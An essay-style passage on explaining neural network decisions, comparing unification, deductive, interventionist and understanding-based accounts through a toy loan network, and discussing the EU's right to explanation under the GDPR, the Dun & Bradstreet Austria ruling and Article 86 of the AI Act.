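Suppose that training on some task can produce either of two mechanisms, P and Q, and that researchers find P in two networks trained on the same data with different seeds. One account says that the data determine the mechanism, though nobody knows in advance which one will result. Each network then has a probability of 1/2 of using P, and because both always use the same mechanism, the probability that both use P is also 1/2. The ratio of this joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2, so the account scores 1 bit using logarithms to base 2. A rival account says that chance determines the mechanism separately for each seed. The probability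 that both use P is then 1/4, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

If ten networks all used P, the first account would score 9 bits, because it needs one yes-or-no fact and its rival needs ten. But if even one network used Q, the first account would score minus infinity, because it would have given that result a probability of zero.

They define unification as the average of the same quantity over the observations that an account leads us to expect, so the two accounts of a pair of networks again score 1 and 0. Unlike co-explanation, unification depends only on the account, not on the data that researchers have.

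Kitcher's standards concern patterns of argument, not probabilities, so they can give different results from the co-explanation measure. An account that predicts every observation with certainty has a co-explanation of 0, because the observations' joint probability and their separate probabilities all equal 1. The loan network's formula, combined with the applicants' details, therefore scores 0. Newton's laws, combined with the planets' masses and starting positions, also score 0, although Kitcher considers those laws an exemplary case of unification.

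The formula gives a different result if the account doesn't specify the weights. Someone who knows only the loan network's layout can't predict applicant A's score, but learning other applicants' scores would help, because the same unknown weights produced them all. The scores are therefore not independent, and the formula can give the layout a value above 0. Prasetya's count of premises also depends on how we treat the weights.

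A claim can score high without explaining anything. The claim that the barometer falls exactly when a storm is coming earns 1 bit if each happens half the time, although neither explains the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such cases by separately requiring that explanations trace causes step by step. They also warn, following work by Wojtowicz and DeDeo, that conspiracy theories do well on co-explanation because they connect many odd facts through one hidden plot. A preference for simplicity is meant to rule these out, but the field has no agreed measure of simplicity.

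Their standard of lawfulness is looser than Hempel's. An explanation must appeal to general laws about neural networks, but its conclusion needn't follow from them.

They find that current methods neglect both unification and lawfulness. Researchers who study circuits mostly describe one circuit at a time, even when two related tasks share components, and often have no general principle for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They reached these verdicts by applying a written rubric, not by calculating the formulas, so other judges might disagree. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper on shuffling networks, which uses compact proofs, the method they rate highest.

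They also apply the framework to what they call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the computation for one input. They accept that this record proves what the output is, but criticize it because it compresses nothing, states no law and treats every input separately. The last criticism is too harsh by Kitcher's standards, because the records for two applicants follow the same schema at every node. The compression criticism is fair, since the record includes every weight.

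### The brute facts that remain

Listing every output of a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, without explaining any of them, would take about 1.1 billion numbers, 64 scores for each possible input. The accounts in the table reduce the unexplained numbers to between 4,000 and 16,000. But a network with the dimensions that Gross and colleagues give has 8,320 parameters. The best account leaves about half that many numbers unexplained and another leaves about twice as many, so the accounts compress the behaviour little, if at all, compared with the parameters.

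How much this matters depends on what researchers want to explain. They still need the parameters to explain a model's exact scores for one input, but they can explain its general behaviour with far less. One pattern covers all 151 transformers and implies, at least for most inputs, that they nearly always find the largest number. The same is true of about half the card-shuffling networks. This is unification in Kitcher's sense, and the proofs show that the premises are close enough to the truth to support the conclusion.

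Prasetya further demands an explanation of why the weights are as they are. The ranking by number of corners is a step towards this, but it gives only how often networks learn a representation, not which one a given network will learn. Wu and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Morwani and others for networks whose nodes square their sums instead of applying max(0, …). In such networks, of all weights of a given overall size, those that separate right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin must have the features that Chughtai's team observed. If training tends towards such weights, a single principle about training would explain why the features appear, though each network's exact weights would still depend on chance.

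None of this carries over easily to the breast-density classifier. Clock arithmetic and shuffling have short, exact mathematical descriptions, and the mechanisms researchers found in the networks follow those descriptions closely. A few principles may describe these networks only because their tasks are so simple to describe. Breast-density grading has no comparable formula that the classifier could have learned. As an image network, the classifier may well have curve detectors in its early layers, and a general account of why image networks develop them would explain some of its weights, but not why it graded one breast as dense and another as fatty.

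## Cause, understanding and the legal right to an explanation

Even if the deduction of applicant A's refusal is sound and its general premise is a law, A could agree with every line and still not notice that a slightly smaller debt would have brought approval. A patient who asked why a mammogram received its grade would get a deduction with 11 million parameters and be unable to follow it. Causal theories of explanation address the information A is missing, and theories of understanding address the patient's difficulty. European law now gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, so courts also have to decide what a correct derivation leaves out.

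### What would have changed the decision

Woodward, who criticised Kitcher for treating all kinds of unification alike, has his own causal theory, called interventionism. On this theory, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change from outside that can affect the outcome only through the thing it changes. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand wouldn't bring on a storm, so the needle's position doesn't cause storms. For Woodward, an explanation must include a generalisation that correctly describes how the outcome would differ under at least some interventions on the conditions the explanation cites.

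A bank clerk could intervene on A's application by entering it again with one number altered:

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (income 4, debt 3, postcode digit 7) | −2 | Refused |
| Debt of 2 | 3 | Approved |
| Income of 5 | 0 | Refused |
| Income of 6 | 2 | Approved |
| Any other postcode digit | −2 | Refused |

A's income and debt therefore both explain the refusal, but the postcode doesn't. Interventions also settle the direction of explanation. If the clerk overwrote A's score with a 3, A would still have a debt of 3, so the score doesn't explain the debt. Hempel's conditions gave the wrong result in both cases because they allowed irrelevant premises and backward derivations.

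Much of the information in the table is already in the premises of the DN explanation. L1, the formula for the network's scores, covers every application, so L1 and the supposition that A's debt is 2 together entail a score of 3. But the deduction of the refusal applies L1 only to A's actual numbers. The narrower premise "The bank refuses everyone with an income of 4 and a debt of 3" also entails the refusal, and it leaves open what happens to people with a debt of 2. Whether a DN explanation contains the counterfactual therefore depends on which general premise it uses.

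Neither premise gives the direction of explanation, because we can also use L1 to deduce A's debt from the score. We also need the results of interventions to rule out that backward derivation.

Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's theory aside because they think it brings in pragmatic considerations, such as whether an explanation is "deeper or more satisfying" than another, which shouldn't count against a phenomenon's being explainable. This is a weak reason, because the bank's system would have given approval at a debt of 2 whether or not anyone found that explanation satisfying. The theory also posed little threat to their argument. A formula with a trillion parameters can describe the results of interventions as correctly as one with 11, so complexity alone doesn't stop it from explaining.

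### Advice that fails

In 2018 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that people should receive counterfactuals as explanations of automated decisions. Each counterfactual states which values led to a score and which other values would have led to a different one if everything else had stayed the same. A bank can find them by running its model on altered applications, without disclosing the model's parameters. According to Páez, the three wanted explanations to help people act as well as understand.

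There are usually many counterfactuals. A would have got the loan with one unit less debt or with two units more income. A program that looks for the smallest change will report the change in debt if it counts all units equally, but the change in income if it counts one unit of debt as three units of income. Páez points out that there is no principled way to choose how to measure the size of a change. He also cites work by Slack and others in which slight changes to the input led the search to drastically different counterfactuals.

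A true counterfactual about an application can also be bad advice. Suppose A reads that an income of 6 would have been enough and borrows one unit to buy a van, which raises A's income by two. The new application has an income of 6 and a debt of 4, and its score is −3, lower than before. The bank's statement was true because it described a change in income with the debt held constant, but A couldn't make that change without also increasing the debt.

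Many counterfactual methods assume that the inputs are causally independent in this way. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, whose work Páez discusses, argue that advice on reversing a decision needs a causal model of both the applicant's world and the algorithm. They admit that this model is rarely known. Explaining the refusal is easier, because the clerk's interventions involve only the form and the bank's software.

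### From one case to a rule

Páez objects more generally that counterfactual methods show people how to change an output but not why it changes. The statement "With a debt of 2, you would have got the loan" doesn't show A whether the bank has a fixed limit on debt or weighs debt against income.

In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022), Buijsman answers this complaint using Woodward's theory. He holds that an explanation of an algorithm is a generalisation that shows what happens in counterfactual cases, so a single case helps only if it suggests a reasonable generalisation. One generalisation explains more deeply than another if it has more abstract variables, a broader scope or greater accuracy.

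For the loan network, we can write out a generalisation that covers everyone:

- With a debt of 2 or less, applicants need an income higher than their debt.
- With a debt of 3, they need an income of at least 6.
- With a debt of 4, they need an income of at least 8.
- With a debt of 5 or more, nobody gets a loan.

This rule gives the right decision for all 1,210 possible applicants. It also explains why one unit of debt mattered so much for A, since going from a debt of 2 to 3 doubles the income an applicant needs. A person can follow the rule without knowing what a node is, and by Buijsman's criteria it is a deeper explanation than the single counterfactual.

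Nobody can write such a rule for most large models, so people have to trade one merit against another. Luciano Floridi and David Watson (2021) call this choice an "explanation game". As Erasmus and colleagues summarise it, players score explanations on accuracy, simplicity and relevance to find the best balance. For the loan network, a small decision tree is simple but agrees with only 91% of the decisions. The rule above is longer but always gives the right decision, and the 11 parameters also give the exact score. None of these is both simpler and more accurate than another, and the best choice depends on whether the person asking is an applicant, a loan officer or an engineer.

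### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues accept that a full deduction from a network's parameters may not help people understand the network. They argue that complexity can stop people from understanding a network but not from explaining it. Drawing on several recent philosophers, they hold that understanding something requires having an explanation of it and meeting a further condition, which depends partly on the person. Philosophers disagree about whether that condition is grasping the explanation, finding the theory behind it intelligible or something else. On any of these views, an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist doesn't. It follows that people can explain something without understanding it.

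Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as doing something to an explanation to produce another, more understandable one. An interpretation is partial if it leaves the explanandum the same. For example, we could replace the 11 parameters with the lending rule and still explain A's refusal. A partial interpretation may also keep the premises and conclusion and change only the reasoning between them, as when a mathematician finds a short proof of a theorem that previously had only a long computer proof.

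A total interpretation changes the explanandum as well as the explanans. Suppose an explanation shows that a variable v is relevant to a classifier's grades, and someone then discovers that v stands for tissue that looks white on an X-ray. Replacing v with "white tissue" throughout gives a new explanation, whose explanandum is that white tissue is relevant to the grades. This helps only if the new explanandum is suitably related to the old one.

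One interpretation is local relative to another if it explains only some of what the other explains. For example, the formula for everyone's score can be restricted to applicants with a debt of 2 or less. The second middle node is always 0 for them, so the formula simplifies to 2 × max(0, income − debt) − 1. This is exactly right for those applicants, but A isn't one of them.

Many interpretations are also approximate. This conflicts with the definition given by Erasmus and colleagues, which requires an interpretation to produce an explanation, because an approximation without a stated margin of error fails Hempel's truth condition. They have to add a margin of error, relax the condition, or accept that some interpretations start from an explanation and produce something that isn't one.

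### Understanding without explanation

Páez would give up the truth condition and, with it, the aim of explaining opaque models. He proposes that researchers aim for "understandable AI" and judge a method by whether people can use the model successfully after seeing the method's output. He considers it largely irrelevant whether anyone calls the result an explanation.

He distinguishes this understanding from knowing a cause. A student who can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming may not know how, and needs a model of the climate to connect the two. Following the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Petri Ylikoski and Henk de Regt, he treats understanding as an ability. People who understand a system can work out what would happen if something about it were different, and they may be able to repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it. Researchers can test these abilities without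 guessing what anyone is thinking.

On this view, surrogate models that are only "true enough" can provide understanding. Páez accepts that different users need different models. The small tree for the loan network misleads A, but it would help a manager estimate how many applicants the bank will reject.

His measure is harder to reconcile with his complaint about counterfactuals. If understanding is successful use, and A uses a counterfactual to get the loan, it isn't obvious why A lacks understanding. He could reply that A must also succeed in new cases. Someone who knows only that a debt of 2 would have been low enough to get the loan can't predict how the bank would treat an applicant with an income of 7 and a debt of 4, whereas someone who knows the lending rule can predict a refusal.

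Prasetya defends an objective kind of understanding, one that doesn't depend on anyone's abilities. On the unificationist account, he says, people achieve it by systematising their beliefs efficiently, however hard the resulting theory is to learn.

### A trillion parameters

Ergo, the open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, makes the differences between these views clearer. Suppose an engineer downloads the complete file, adds a prompt and a full description of the software and hardware, and asks whether all of this together explains why the model produced a particular token.

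Woodward's theory supports treating the list of parameters as an explanation, because the parameters determine what the output would have been if the prompt had been different. But nobody can work out what those other outputs would be by reading the list.

For Erasmus and colleagues, the list supplies a DN explanation that nobody understands, and interpretation would have to start from it. Páez would deny that it explains or provides understanding, because no reader could use it to predict the model's output. The engineer could get perfect predictions by loading the file onto a computer and running it with a different prompt, but if that counted as successful use, everyone with a copy of a model would understand it. A test of understanding therefore has to forbid running the model. De Regt's standard already does this, since he requires scientists to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences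 without exact calculation.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), combines several theories of understanding into a list of conditions that shows more exactly where the engineer falls short. To understand something, a person must have an explanation that is correct, at least in central respects, and contains no irrelevant information. They must also accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to draw inferences from it. Beisbart is mainly interested in whether networks help scientists understand things like the weather, but the same conditions can apply to understanding a network.

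The engineer's list is correct, and the engineer has good reason to accept it. Only 55 billion of Ergo's parameters are active for any one token, so the list contains irrelevant information, but removing it still leaves 55 billion. The engineer mainly lacks the ability to draw inferences. Beisbart takes examples of this ability from Alison Hills, who requires people to be able to explain the matter in their own words and to work out what would follow if the facts were slightly different, but nobody can do either with 55 billion numbers.

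The list provides no objective understanding if we count premises as Prasetya does. If we instead count the parameters as fillings in a shared pattern, the pattern does provide some, although no person could say why the model chose the token. Such understanding would describe the state of a science and would not help someone with a question about one decision.

### What people do with a model they can see

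If understanding is an ability, experiments can measure whether showing people a model's workings improves it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe a series of such experiments, with 3,800 participants, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of the apartment's features. The model they saw had either two features or eight, and they were shown either its weights as well or only the features and the prediction. The models were otherwise functionally identical, so any difference in how people did had to come from what they saw.

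People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its price estimate for a new apartment, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as greatly overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them.

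The models were short formulas, much easier to read than any neural network, so the results don't show how well experts would do with a tool for studying large models. But the results do create a problem for measuring understanding by successful use. Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights did well on one test of use, predicting the model's outputs, but seeing weights made people worse at another, catching a model's errors. Páez accepts that there is no single benchmark for understanding, but an employer deciding what to show staff needs to know which of these abilities matters more.

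Páez reports a study by van der Waa and others (2021) in which participants tried to identify the factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Those who saw only counterfactuals did no better at either task than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules became better at identifying the decisive factor, but not at predicting new advice. This supports Buijsman's view that a counterfactual needs a generalisation to go with it, although a generalisation ought also to help people predict, and the rules in this experiment didn't. Such tests are fairly rare. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included a study with users.

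### A ten-euro phone contract

Courts have had to choose among these standards. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency claimed its method was a trade secret. It told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

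A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. Apart from the other scores, the disclosure would be close to a DN explanation, with CK's data as the particular conditions and the formula as the general premise.

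The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It held that a company must explain even a complex process, and that merely handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

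The judges also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. They left that to the Vienna court and didn't make counterfactuals compulsory. They required an intelligible explanation because CK has a right to contest the decision, which she can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

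### What the theories and the law would accept

Suppose that the loan network's bank is in Austria and has to write to A. Here is how each theory would treat four possible letters, with the likely result under the judgment in the last column:

| What the letter contains | Hempel | Kitcher | Woodward | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters, A's data and the arithmetic | Yes, if the general premise is a law | Yes, if parameters are fillings | Yes | Not by itself, if the formula is complex |
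| "We refuse everyone with an income of 4 and a debt of 3" | Yes, if this is a derivative law | No, a broader pattern covers it | No, it doesn't say what would change the result | Doubtful |
| "With a debt of 2, you would have got the loan" | No, it doesn't entail the refusal | No, it isn't a derivation | Only in part, since it gives no general rule | Possibly |
| The lending rule for every debt and income | Yes, if this is a derivative law | As part of a longer derivation | Yes | Probably |

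The law requires an explanation that the person can follow, which Hempel did not. It does require the explanation to be true, as he did, since the company has to describe the procedure it "actually applied". The judges told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had arrived at the unfavourable profile if the Vienna court found that this profile differed from the result CK had received.

A letter based on the small decision tree would probably fail for the same reason, because the tree isn't the rule the bank applied. The law therefore seems to require more truth than Páez's standard does, at least where an approximation would mislead the person about their own case.

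A single counterfactual can be true and still leave out a reason that A would want to contest. Another bank might use the same formula but add 3 points to the score of everyone outside postcode area 7. A, who lives in area 7, would still score −2 and would still be approved with a debt of 2. But A would also have scored 1, and got the loan, by living somewhere else. A letter that mentioned only the debt would omit the role of the postcode, which is the fact most useful for a complaint about discrimination. The judgment refers to variation in "the personal data taken into account", which suggests that the bank would have to cover the postcode as well.

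Listing the data that went into a decision isn't enough either. The original loan network takes in A's postcode but gives it no weight, so an accurate list of inputs would wrongly suggest that the postcode had mattered. The judgment requires that people can understand which of their data a company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, adds "and how they have been used".

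Counterfactuals are practical for companies that rent closed models, because these companies can still alter an application and run it again. If the owner of a formula claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. A judge might therefore read the full formula while the applicant receives a short account of how the data affected the result.

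### Article 86

The GDPR's right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers some decisions in which a person takes part. The article applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

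This wording requires less detail about the algorithm than the expert in CK's case called for. A bank might satisfy it with an explanation sketch, by telling A that a loan officer relied on the network's score and that A's debt was too high for A's income. No judgment like *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has yet settled how much more, if anything, Article 86 requires.

Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those under point 2. Annex III includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A breast-density classifier in a European hospital would normally come under Annex I, which deals with products such as medical devices, so patients couldn't rely on the article.

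It is now less clear when the right takes effect. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date appears to be unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the right exists only for decisions based on such systems. A bank could therefore argue that applicants can't use Article 86 until December 2027. In the meantime, applicants refused by a fully automated decision can still rely on the GDPR.
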